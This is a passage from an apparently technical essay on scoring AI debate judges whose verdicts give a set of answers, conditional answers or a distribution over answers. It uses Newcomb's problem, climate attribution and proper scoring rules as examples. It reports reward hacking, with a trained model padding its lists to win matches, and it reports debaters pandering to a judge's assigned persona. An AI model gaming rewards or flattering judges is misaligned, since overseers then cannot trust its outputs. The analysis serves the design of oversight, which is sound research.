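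*PERSPECTRA*, another benchmark, combines Reddit discussions with arguments from Kialo, a website where users arrange points for and against a claim. It covers 762 positions on 100 controversial topics, with several differently worded versions of each. One of its tasks is to count the distinct opinions in a text, and models tend to count too many. A judge with this fault would list the same answer twice in different words, so developers should merge duplicates before scoring.

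*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared the considerations in people's writing with those in models' responses. Some models covered nearly the whole range, but the rarer considerations were disproportionately missing. This could matter a great deal in a debate, because the best objection to a popular answer may be one that few people have thought of.

A scorer also has to distinguish answers that the judge accepts from those it only mentions. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) found that alignment training leads a language model to combine in one long response the information it would previously have spread over several. They labelled the stance of responses "yes", "no", "both" or "other", where "both" means that a response gives information from the positive and the negative perspective. A good verdict on the cause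 of warming might be labelled "both" because it describes the case for natural causes before explaining why it fails, but it should still count as naming only one defensible answer.

### Training a model to cover a reference set

The closest work to rewarding set verdicts is *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026). It trains single models without debate. Given a social situation, such as playing video games when there is no work to do, the model lists several perspectives on it and then summarises them.

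The reference perspectives came from ValuePrism, a dataset in which a language model wrote the perspectives and people reviewed them. Fu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and added perspectives where too few remained. This left 30,781 situations with at least five perspectives each.

To score a response, a small model measures how similar in meaning each listed perspective is to each reference perspective. The scorer pairs two perspectives only if each is the other's closest match and their similarity is at least 0.70. It uses each perspective at most once, so a vague sentence can't match several references. In a test on paraphrased perspectives, this method matched every perspective in a list correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 82% for the best language model tested. Scoring real responses is harder because the trained model writes its own perspectives instead of paraphrasing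 the references.

The reward is the sum of three parts.

| Part of the reward | What it measures | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of reference perspectives that the response matches | 1.5 |
| Uniqueness | Share of listed perspectives that do not repeat one another | 0.3 |
| Format | Use of the required layout, without repeated lines | 0.2 |

For each situation, the training algorithm samples several responses and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The main test estimates how far a response entails the reference perspectives. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, averaged 27.2 out of 100 when prompted for several perspectives. After training, it averaged 46.7 without being asked for them. The much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with the prompt. Training with this reward made the models produce lists resembling the reference sets, though the comparison favours models trained on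 the same kind of data.

Removing the uniqueness part of the reward barely affected coverage, but it lowered the uniqueness score from 98.0 to 89.8 on situations with ten reference perspectives. Responses also kept growing longer after about 20 training steps. Fu and colleagues call this reward hacking, since the model was adding text to improve its chance of a match. Giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage caused the opposite problem and lowered the main test score on the ten-perspective situations from 42.3 to 32.0.

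Fu and colleagues also tested their models on OvertonBench, using an AI judge in place of human raters, but they changed the judge's prompt. Under the original prompt, the judge decides whether a user would feel that the whole response represents their view, which often favours one-sided responses. Under the new prompt, it decides whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the user's. With the new prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 0.43 after training, compared with 0.34 when they only prompted it for several perspectives. GPT-5.4 scored 0.44. Fu and colleagues call this an adjusted setting, and their scores are not comparable with the 0.39 that Poole-Dayan and colleagues reported. The new question suits a set verdict better, because someone who takes one box can recognise that a verdict includes their answer without agreeing with all of it.

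The reward has no term for validity. Its effect on the two running examples is easy to calculate if the scorer matches every answer correctly and the format is perfect. The coverage reward rises in steps, with 0.9 for matching half of the reference set and 1.5 for matching at least 80%.

| Reference set | Judge's list | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| One box, two boxes | One box | 1.4 |
| One box, two boxes | One box, two boxes | 2.0 |
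| One box, two boxes | One box, two boxes, toss a coin | 2.0 |
| Human cause | Human cause | 2.0 |
| Human cause | Human cause, natural causes | 2.0 |

A judge trained this way would lose nothing by listing natural causes as a defensible explanation of the warming. If it were unsure what the reference set contained, its best strategy would be to list every distinct answer it could think of. The uniqueness term would not penalize this, because natural and human causes are different answers. The problem could not show up clearly in Fu and colleagues' training data, where every situation had at least five accepted perspectives and no question had a single right answer.

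A simple repair would be to replace the coverage term with F0.5. A verdict that names both causes of warming would then earn 0.56 of the maximum for that term instead of all of it. Nobody has tested this change, and mistakes in the reference set would do more harm under it. A judge who found a defensible answer that the developers had overlooked would lose precision. Debaters should therefore be able to defend an answer that isn't in the reference set, and the developers could add it if it survives the debate.

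### Counting answers instead of reasons

Most of these datasets count perspectives, and several perspectives may support the same answer. In a sample response about the video games, one of Fu and colleagues' trained models lists ten perspectives. Autonomy, the right to leisure and the right to privacy all support playing, while productivity, responsibility and the duty to contribute to society count against it. The ten mostly favour one of two answers, that playing is fine or that it isn't.

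Listing reasons instead of answers in the reference set can distort the score of a set verdict. Suppose a reference set for Newcomb's problem lists three reasons for taking one box and one reason for taking both. A judge that gives only the three reasons for taking one box has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75. It scores 0.86 under F1 and 0.94 under F0.5, although it has left out one of the two answers. Merging duplicates would not help, because the three reasons are different. Developers would have to group the reasons by the answer they support and score the answers.

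In a debate between a proposer and a critic, the proposer could receive 2F − 1, where F is the score of its list, and the critic could receive 1 − 2F, so that the payoffs sum to zero. Under F0.5, a perfect list would earn the proposer +1, a list that omits "two boxes" +0.67, one that adds the coin toss +0.43, and one that gives both causes of warming +0.11.

But if the developers already have a reliable reference set, they can score the proposer's list without a judge, and the critic's arguments don't affect the reward. Reference sets are more useful for testing the judge. Developers could compare its verdicts with the reference sets where they have them, and use it to reward debaters on other questions only if it does well. The test would need questions with one defensible answer as well as questions with several, because otherwise a judge could pass by listing every answer the debaters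 propose.

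## Scoring a verdict that depends on a stated value or theory

A conditional verdict suits questions whose answer depends on a value or theory. On Newcomb's problem, it pairs one theory of rational choice with taking one box and another with taking both, while a set verdict lists the two answers without the theories behind them. A conditional verdict is also easier to score, because a judge can check whether an answer follows from a theory without first deciding whether the theory is right.

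### From steerable pluralism to a conditional verdict

Sorensen and colleagues define steerable pluralism using a set A of attributes that a model should be able to reflect, such as values, schools of thought or the outlooks of particular groups. For a question x and an attribute a in A:

- A response y faithfully reflects a if y is consistent with a or follows from it.
- A model M is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if its response M(x, a) faithfully reflects a, whichever a the user chooses.

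A conditional verdict is then a list of pairs (a, y), each meaning "given a, the answer is y".

A judge should require y to follow from a combined with facts that both debaters accept, because requiring only that y be consistent with a is too weak. For example, utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being, is consistent with the claim that natural causes produced the recent warming, because the theory has no bearing on what warmed the planet.

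Some attributes don't determine a single answer. Sorensen and colleagues point out that an ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer to a hard moral question, while members of a population may disagree. A verdict "given utilitarianism" is therefore easier to score than one "given the views of Americans".

Newcomb's problem has two conditions that do determine an answer. Evidential decision theory tells a person to treat the choice as evidence about what the opaque box holds. If the predictor is right with probability p, the expected winnings are

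one box: 1,000,000p
two boxes: 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000.

In Newcomb's problem with the standard payoffs of $1,000 and $1,000,000, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, slightly better than a coin toss. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes, so it recommends taking both boxes, which yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. A judge can confirm with arithmetic what each theory recommends, even though the choice between the theories remains open.

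A conditional verdict is pluralistic only if its conditions lead to different answers and each condition is itself defensible.

### A scoring procedure

The game between a proposer and a critic extends naturally to conditional verdicts. This version is a proposal, not a tested design:

1. The proposer lists some conditions and gives an answer for each, such as "given evidential decision theory, one box".
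2. The critic attacks the list. It can argue that an answer does not follow from its condition, that a condition is indefensible, or that the list lacks a defensible condition with a different answer.
3. For each condition, a separate copy of the judge reads the debate with an instruction to reason from that condition. It scores, from 0 to 1, how well the answer and the proposer's reasoning follow.
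4. A formula combines these scores into a single score, S. The proposer receives 2S − 1 and the critic receives 1 − 2S.

Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for combining the ratings of a jury. If n judges give scores j₁ to jₙ, the combined score is

S = ((1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

A larger α gives low scores more weight. When α is 0, S is the average. When α is 1, S is instead defined as the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit, S approaches the lowest score. Another option is to count only scores above some threshold as approval. These rules can rank the same verdicts differently, as these invented scores show.

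| Verdict on Newcomb's problem | Evidential judge | Causal judge | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum | Both above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough on one box, careless on two | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.40 | No |
| Adequate on both | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Yes |

The average lets a proposer neglect a difficult condition and rewards padding the verdict with redundant ones. If the careless proposer splits evidential decision theory into three nearly identical conditions that each score 1, its average rises from 0.70 to 0.85.

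Padding can't raise the minimum, because adding a condition can only lower it or leave it unchanged. For the same reason, the minimum rewards leaving conditions out. A proposer who drops causal decision theory scores 1 under both rules if the critic can't add it back. If the critic can add it and have it count as 0, the average falls to 0.5 and the minimum to 0.

Taking the minimum also lets the harshest judge set the reward. If each judge has an independent 10% chance of wrongly giving a low score, a sound verdict with two conditions fails 19% of the time, and one with five conditions fails 41% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues warn that jurors' ratings may not share a common scale, which would make this problem worse. A threshold reduces the effect of small differences between judges, but it gives a proposer no reason to improve a conditional that already passes. For a short list of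 conditions, the minimum seems the best of these rules, provided the critic can add to the list.

### Approval from every camp

Developers could instead show the whole verdict to people from each camp and ask whether they approve. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of political neutrality on this idea. A response is on the Pareto frontier if no other response gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The neutral response is the one on the frontier for which the two sides' approval is closest to equal, which the paper calls the point of maximum equal approval.

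If the choice were not limited to responses on the frontier, a refusal that both sides rate at 0.2 would count as more neutral than an answer they rate at 0.80 and 0.75. A response on the frontier that both sides rate equally also has the highest minimum rating. When there are only a few responses to choose from, picking the closest ratings and picking the highest minimum can lead to different responses. Ratings of 0.55 and 0.70 are closer together than ratings of 0.80 and 0.60, but their minimum is lower.

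Stray and colleagues tested the definition on 20 divisive issues in the United States, including abortion and gun control. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts and generated eight responses to each. Five were the default responses of different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three. Two of these argued for opposite sides, and the third gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. The 7,434 participants stated their own positions, and each rated four responses without knowing which model had written them.

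The balanced responses reached maximum equal approval most often. The two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average, and their approval was less than 10% lower than that of responses arguing the participant's own side. This is encouraging for conditional verdicts, which also present each view separately.

But approval is a poor measure of whether an answer follows from a view, since a camp might approve of a badly argued paragraph that flatters its members. Participants' ratings of approval, bias, fairness and inclusion were strongly correlated, and Stray and colleagues conclude that all four measure ideologically motivated approval.

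The experimenters deliberately left out purely factual disputes. They would ask whether people favour carbon taxes, for example, but not whether climate change is occurring. If they had divided people by whether they accept that humans cause global warming, requiring approval from both camps would have let deniers veto the correct answer. Developers should therefore use this rule only on questions that depend on values.

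### Judges with an assigned view

The scoring procedure requires an AI judge to reason from a view given in its instructions. Two studies gave AI judges personas or prior beliefs, but both used factual claims with known answers. They tested whether the judges found the truth and did not test whether they reasoned faithfully from a view.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States. Half had mainstream beliefs about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. They judged claims from a set of 121, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds. In consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned answer, which was right half the time.

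Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The mainstream and sceptical groups each gained about seven percentage points from debate. The comparison may overstate debate's advantage over consultancy, because the debate sessions came later and used only 51 of the participants, whom the experimenters had chosen for their thoughtful engagement. In the final version of the paper, Rahman and colleagues add human judges of climate claims and report that debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10% across the two topics.

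GPT-4o also judged the COVID-19 debates while playing the participants, with each person's age, education, politics and beliefs about the virus in its instructions. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona.

Higher accuracy did not mean that the judges imitated people better. After a debate, judges with personas agreed with the corresponding person's verdict 66.1% of the time, slightly less than the 67.9% for judges without one. For sceptics, agreement was 64.8% with a persona and 70.4% without. These results only weakly support using a persona to represent how someone with a given view would judge a debate.

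Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that assigned beliefs had mixed effects in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic aircraft, and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides. The study included 507 people across five conditions. About half started with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. When individuals judged a debate alone, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

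The AI judges received their general beliefs in their instructions, and again half the beliefs were false.

| AI judge | Accuracy of all judges, before → after debate | Accuracy of judges with a false belief, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3% → 50.8% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5% → 52.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% → 60.1% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

GPT-4o also improved significantly, from 53.8% to 60.9%. None of the three small open models did, however the experimenters induced the belief.

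Judges with false beliefs mostly kept them, which is a failure if the aim is to find the truth but partly what developers want for a conditional verdict. A judge assigned causal decision theory should keep that theory however well a debater argues for its rival, but should still be open to persuasion about whether "two boxes" follows from it. Carro and colleagues told their judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they heard strong enough reasons, and they suspect that some judges found these instructions contradictory. A better instruction, which neither study tried, would fix the theory and leave only the inference open to argument.

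Carro and colleagues' panel results also support having the judges score separately. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after the debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. If an evidential judge and two causal judges had to agree on a score, the evidential judge might give in.

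### Conditions that restate the answer

A debater can make any answer follow from a condition by building the answer into it. "Given that a rational person leaves the transparent box behind, take one box" is valid but empty. The same is true of "given that natural cycles explain recent temperatures, natural causes produced the warming". A judge who checks only whether the answer follows would give both full marks.

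Changing the question can expose a condition that merely restates "one box" or "two boxes", because its answer never changes, while a decision theory's answer can. If the predictor does no better than a coin toss, evidential decision theory gives an expected $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for two, so it now favours taking both. If the predictor fills the opaque box only after watching the choice, the choice causes what is inside, so causal decision theory now favours taking one.

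The critic could propose variations like these, and the judge for that condition could answer them before seeing the proposer's answers. The same test works for values. A concern for animals should help answer other questions about animals, not only whether to use pigs in medical experiments.

### Caricatured perspectives

Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes can stereotype the people they are meant to represent. A verdict could similarly misrepresent causal decision theorists by claiming that they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem because they doubt the predictor, when they can accept that the predictor is almost always right and still take both. A judge who misunderstands the theory in the same way will score that verdict highly.

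Checking the judge's final answers may not reveal this. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) compared the weight that language models and organisations gave to different features of a case, using 1,000 European Court of Human Rights decisions about the right to a fair trial. Ten models' similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 means the same relative weights. In this domain, models with more similar weights also predicted the court's decisions more accurately.

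Weller and Barkett found a different pattern in 600 consumer credit decisions. Five models matched the lender's decisions about equally often, with accuracies between 44% and 54%, but they applied very different policies. The share of applicants they rated as good risks ranged from 5.5% to 68%.

Describing the court's weights to the models brought some of those that had matched the court least much closer to it, and Claude Haiku 4.5's similarity rose by 0.68. This suggests giving a judge a written account of a theory, preferably by someone who holds it, instead of just the theory's name. That may not be enough, since similarity in the credit cases never rose above 0.21 even when the models were given the weights. Developers could also ask people who hold the theory whether they recognise their view in the verdict, which is a narrower question than whether they approve of the whole verdict.

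Debaters may also pander to a judge's persona. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, let four models choose which side to argue on 145 subjective questions. Each model saw a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own earlier answers, and the models tended to choose the side that suited the judge. The actual judge had no persona, so the experiment shows that debaters try to please a judge but doesn't show that pandering works. Debaters have less to exploit if they know only which theory the judge will reason from, not its supposed age or politics. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, hiding the persona from the debaters lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

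### Leaving out which condition is better supported

A conditional verdict can be correct throughout and still hide that one position has better support than another. Consider the verdict "given that the temperature records are reliable, humans caused the warming; given that they are not, nobody knows the cause". Both conditionals may be sound, but the dispute is now over whether the records are reliable, and the verdict omits the strong evidence that they are. A scoring rule that checks only whether each answer follows from its condition would give this verdict full marks, so the critic must be able to win by showing that a condition is indefensible.

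That remedy doesn't work if both conditions are defensible but one has better support. Suppose a verdict on Newcomb's problem gets 0.8 approval from each camp. The proposer then adds that evidential decision theory has somewhat better support, and the causal camp's approval falls to 0.6. This lowers both the minimum and the balance. Training on approval would teach the proposer to leave out the ranking even when it is true. Stray and colleagues' balanced responses ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement, so their results don't show how people would react to a ranking.

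Developers could require the proposer to rank the conditions by saying which has better support, or that neither does, and score that ranking separately. Suppose the conditionals and the ranking each determine half the reward. A proposer that gives perfect conditionals but omits the ranking scores +1 on one half and −1 on the other, an average of 0. If it adds a ranking that has a 70% chance of surviving the critic's attack, its expected scores are +1 and +0.4, an average of +0.7.

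A judge with no assigned view would have to assess the ranking, and its own lean could influence the result, as it does when a judge must name a single winner. Here, though, the lean would affect only one explicit claim about the theories, which the critic can attack directly.

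## Scoring a verdict that gives a distribution over answers

A distribution verdict gives each answer a number. Unlike a plain list, it could show that both answers to Newcomb's problem are defensible and that one has more support. But the number may measure something other than support, such as popularity, and the judge will learn to report whatever the developers score it on. No published training run rewards distribution verdicts in debate. The scoring rules below come from forecasting, and applying them to debate is a proposal.

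### Opinion shares and probabilities

Sorensen and colleagues define distributional pluralism relative to a group of people, G, whom a model should represent. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to G if, for a given prompt x, it is as likely to give each response y as the members of G are. Wu and Bodhwani write this as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where P_M is the model's distribution, P_H is the human one and g is the reference group. Surveys can only estimate P_H, so the target is itself uncertain.

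The definition describes a model that gives different answers on different occasions. A judge gives one verdict, so it would state each answer's share instead. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) cites earlier research which found that models generally represent a population's opinions more accurately by stating them directly than through sampled responses. That favours stating the shares, although a later section shows how far AI judges can depart from human opinion.

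A judge who gives "one box" 60% on Newcomb's problem could mean that 60% of some population would take one box, or that the judge is 60% confident that taking one box is rational. These numbers can differ widely, since someone who is sure that taking both boxes is right can still report that most people disagree. Researchers can check the share with a survey, but they would need the right answer to check the probability, and there is no agreed answer. The judge should therefore state which of the two the number is and, for a share, whose opinions it describes.

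### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score that depends on the forecast and on what turns out to be true. Horowitz's argument about credences relied on strictly proper rules, which Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, define formally. Let p be the forecaster's true belief, q its report and s(q, o) its score if the outcome is o. The rule is strictly proper if, for every q that differs from p,

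E_p[s(p, o)] > E_p[s(q, o)],

where E_p is the average the forecaster expects given its belief. Honest reporting is then the only best strategy.

Some natural rules fail this test. Suppose developers set the judge's reward equal to the probability it gave to the right answer. If the judge is 60% confident in one answer and 40% confident in the other, reporting those probabilities gives an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Reporting certainty in the likelier answer gives 0.6, so training would teach the judge to exaggerate its confidence.

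The Brier score avoids this by using squared errors. It compares the judge's number for each answer with 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and adds up the squared differences to get a penalty. If the judge believes that answer i is right with probability pᵢ and reports qᵢ, its expected penalty is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)².

The judge's report does not affect the first sum. The second sum is zero if the judge reports its true beliefs and positive otherwise. The judge in the example expects a penalty of 0.48 if it reports honestly and 0.80 if it claims certainty.

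The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the right answer. It is also strictly proper, but a judge who gave the right answer zero probability receives an infinite penalty.

Developers can use the same rules to reward honest estimates of opinion by picking a survey respondent at random and treating that person's answer as the right one. A judge who expects 60% of respondents to have chosen one box then minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 60%.

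### What the debaters would earn

A reward can favour one answer even when the verdict is a distribution over answers. Suppose the judge gives "one box" 60% and "two boxes" 40%, and each debater's reward is its own answer's share minus its rival's. The rewards are then +0.2 and −0.2. The debaters would expect the same rewards from a judge who must name a winner and picks "one box" 60% of the time, if a win scores +1 and a loss −1. A model that chooses its own answers would therefore drift towards "one box" under either judge.

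Developers could instead ask each debater to propose a distribution. Each debater's reward would be its opponent's Brier penalty minus its own, so the two rewards would add up to zero. If neither debater can influence the outcome that determines the penalties, each does best by reporting the distribution it expects.

The outcome could be a survey respondent's answer, but then the judge and the arguments would have no effect on the reward. Without a survey, the developers could draw an answer at random from the judge's distribution. The debaters would then learn to report 60% and 40% instead of always answering "one box". The judge's lean would still influence the model, but training would no longer exaggerate it. But a persuasive debater could propose an extreme distribution and then argue the judge into agreeing with it.

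### Jensen-Shannon divergence

With a whole survey available, developers can compare the judge's distribution with it directly. A common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. To compare distributions P and Q, it first averages them to get M = ½(P + Q), and then measures how far each is from the average:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)
KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log₂(P(y) / M(y)).

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. Developers could also use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence alone, but KL(P‖Q) is infinite if Q gives zero to an answer that has some share in P. Averaging the distributions first, as the Jensen-Shannon divergence does, prevents this. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare how often human and AI reviewers of the same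 book make each kind of point.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is better for evaluating a judge than for training one, because a judge who is unsure of the target can improve its expected score by exaggerating. Suppose a judge is 70% sure that everyone on a panel chose one box and 30% sure that everyone chose two. The expected share for "one box" is 70%, and reporting that share would give the judge its best expected Brier score. But it would minimize the expected divergence by reporting about 82%. A judge who knows the target still does best by matching it.

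Divergence can also be low when a verdict omits an answer. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 70% of a group choose one answer, 20% another and 10% a third, while a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is only 0.1, even though the model gives no share to an answer that 10% of the group chose. Developers should therefore check separately that every defensible answer has some share.

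Matching a whole population's distribution of answers can hide errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall share of 50% right. Similarly, a judge could perfectly predict how philosophers split on Newcomb's problem while being wrong about which philosophers take one box.

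### Newcomb's problem in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey of professional philosophers' views on 100 questions, including Newcomb's problem. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* lists 1,785 respondents, of whom 714 skipped Newcomb's problem or were not familiar enough with it, leaving 1,071.

| Response | Share, counting people who endorsed several answers | Share, counting only people who endorsed one answer |
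|---|---|---|
| One box | 31.19% | 30.72% |
| Two boxes | 39.03% | 38.47% |
| Other | 30.81% | 30.81% |

Respondents could endorse more than one answer, so the first column adds up to slightly more than 100%. The second column adds up to 100% and can serve as the target distribution. If the respondents were a random sample of philosophers, each share would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

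The next table scores four possible verdicts against this target. The Brier column gives the expected penalty when developers pick one of the 1,071 respondents at random.

| Verdict (one box / two boxes / other) | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30.7% / 38.5% / 30.8% | 0 | 0.66 |
| 33.3% / 33.3% / 33.3% | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| 50% / 50% / 0% | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| 0% / 100% / 0% | 0.41 | 1.23 |

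A verdict that splits evenly between one box and two boxes scores badly because nearly a third of the philosophers chose neither. If the developers drop "other" and rescale the rest, the target becomes 44.4% for one box and 55.6% for two, and the even split's divergence from the target falls from 0.18 to 0.002. How developers treat "other" therefore affects this verdict's score far more than the difference in popularity between the two main answers does.

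The "other" responses cover several different positions. The discussion document from PhilPapers lists extra options including "too unclear to answer", "no fact of the matter" and "agnostic/undecided". A philosopher who chooses "no fact of the matter" makes a claim that would support a pluralistic verdict. One who finds the question too unclear may think it has several readings, and one who is undecided may still believe exactly one answer is right. The published results give one combined share for "other", so they cannot be used to train a judge to distinguish these positions.

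Some of the survey's statistics also merge them. When comparing answers from 2009 and 2020, PhilPeople scores each respondent from 0 for rejecting an answer to 100 for accepting it, and counts all three of those options as 50. This is reasonable for tracking whether philosophers are moving towards one box or two, but a judge's training data should record each option separately.

The choice of population matters too. After Martin Gardner discussed the puzzle in *Scientific American*, 652 readers sent in answers in 1974, and about 74% would have taken one box. A judge could match those readers or the philosophers, but not both, because the more popular answer differs between the two groups.

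### When the popular answer is not the best supported one

The main objection to scoring opinion shares is that it rewards a judge for reporting how popular an answer is, whatever the evidence for it. In an invented example, 60% of the public attribute most of the recent warming to humans and 40% to natural causes. The table gives the Brier penalties for two reports.

| Judge's number for human causes | Expected penalty against a random member of the public | Penalty against the right answer |
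|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.78 | 0.0002 |

Training on the survey would teach the judge to report 60%, even after a debater had shown that the stratosphere is cooling. That figure accurately describes opinion, so it is fine for readers who want to know what the public thinks. But the 40% does not measure how well the evidence supports natural causes. Debaters rewarded according to the same survey shares would have little reason to discuss the evidence.

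One reply is to survey experts. A panel of climate scientists should give natural causes a share close to zero. On Newcomb's problem, though, developers would have to decide whether to count all philosophers as experts or only those who study decision theory. The share of experts who hold a view also depends on who enters the field and what their teachers believed, so the fact that more experts favor taking two boxes does not show that the argument for doing so is stronger. On questions that depend on values, experts may know the arguments better, but it is not clear that their values should count for more.

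Another reply is to ask people after they have heard the arguments. This suits contested questions because it measures the disagreement that remains among informed people. But debate does not remove every mistake. In Carro and colleagues' experiment with known answers, people who judged a debate alone were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Opinion after a debate also depends partly on the debaters' skill. If developers reward debaters for the final shares, they are again rewarding persuasion, and they need a new panel for each question.

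Developers could also remove indefensible answers before they compute the shares, using the "window of reasonableness" that Sorensen and colleagues suggest. Once natural causes are out, human causes receive 100% regardless of the survey results. The filter would also have to test the arguments, not just count how many people believe each answer. Among the answers that pass the filter, the shares still measure popularity, so they would not show whether the case for taking one box is stronger than the case for taking two.

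Asking for the judge's own probabilities avoids the problem of popularity. Developers could train the judge with a proper scoring rule on questions that have known answers, then use it on contested ones. But honest reporting might not carry over to contested questions, and nobody could check whether it had on Newcomb's problem. The probabilities can also be hard to interpret, because a judge who reports 50% for each answer may have found strong and evenly matched arguments, or may have no idea which is right.

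### Why a range is hard to reward

A judge that finds a single probability too precise may prefer to report a range, such as a 40% to 70% chance that the plates of *Stegosaurus* regulated the animal's temperature. The range might reflect thin evidence, or two sets of reasonable standards that give different probabilities. Statisticians call such a report an imprecise probability.

In 2012, the statisticians and philosophers Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no scoring rule for imprecise probabilities can satisfy all of these conditions:

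- the score is a single real number;
- it depends only on the report and on what turns out to be true;
- it changes continuously as the report changes;
- it is strictly proper, so that honesty is the only best strategy for forecasters with a range as well as for those with one probability.

A yes-or-no question shows why these conditions conflict. Let q be the probability a judge gives that the theory about the plates is true, and let the penalty be (1 − q)² if it is true and q² if it is false. A judge who reports 55% then receives a penalty of 0.2025 if the theory is true and 0.3025 if it is false. Developers might score the range from 40% to 70% in one of three ways.

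| Penalty for reporting 40% to 70% | If the theory is true | If it is false | Compared with reporting 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the penalties for 40% and 70% | 0.225 | 0.325 | Worse in both cases |
| Penalty for the midpoint | 0.2025 | 0.3025 | Identical |
| Penalty for whichever end is closer to the truth | 0.09 | 0.16 | Better in both cases |

Averaging the penalties gives the judge a reason to report 55% instead of its range. Using the midpoint gives it no reason to prefer either report. If the developers use the closer end, even a judge who believes the probability is exactly 55% does better by reporting the range, and a range from 0% to 100% carries no penalty.

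Every other formula has the same problem. A graph can show why, with the penalty if the theory is true on one axis and the penalty if it is false on the other. As q goes from 0% to 100%, the single probabilities trace an unbroken curve. Any range also has a point on this graph. If the point lies on the curve, some single probability scores exactly the same. If it lies on the side with higher penalties, some single probability scores better in both cases. If it lies on the side with lower penalties, the range scores better than some single probability in both cases, and a judge who believes that probability has a reason to lie by reporting the range. Adding a penalty for wide ranges, like the penalties for long lists in a set verdict, only moves the point to another place on the graph, where one of these three outcomes still applies.

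In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem against the philosopher Jim Joyce. Joyce holds that whether beliefs are rational depends on how close they are to the truth, and that a set of probability functions represents beliefs better than a single one. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that he cannot hold both claims. For an AI judge, the result means that developers cannot train the judge to report ranges honestly just by giving each report a continuous numerical score. It does not show that ranges are irrational or useless.

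Singh and colleagues trace the difficulty to indecision. A judge with a range of probabilities has no single expected score for a report, because each probability gives a different one. It can clearly prefer one report to another only if the first does at least as well under every probability in the range. They prove that if honest reports must always pass this test, the rule has to give every report the same score, so it can't reward honesty.

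### Ways around the impossibility result

Singh and colleagues propose that whoever uses the forecast should tell the forecaster how they will turn a range into a decision, such as by acting on its midpoint or preparing for the worst case. The forecaster then receives a share of the benefit from the decision. This gives it no reason to lie, but different reports may still earn it the same reward. If the developers always act on the midpoint, a judge earns the same by reporting 40% to 70%, 50% to 60%, or 55%.

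To make honesty the only best strategy, the developers announce a set of possible methods and pick one at random after the judge reports. Suppose they draw a weight w between 0 and 1 and, for the range from 40% to 70%, act on the probability

0.4w + 0.7(1 − w).

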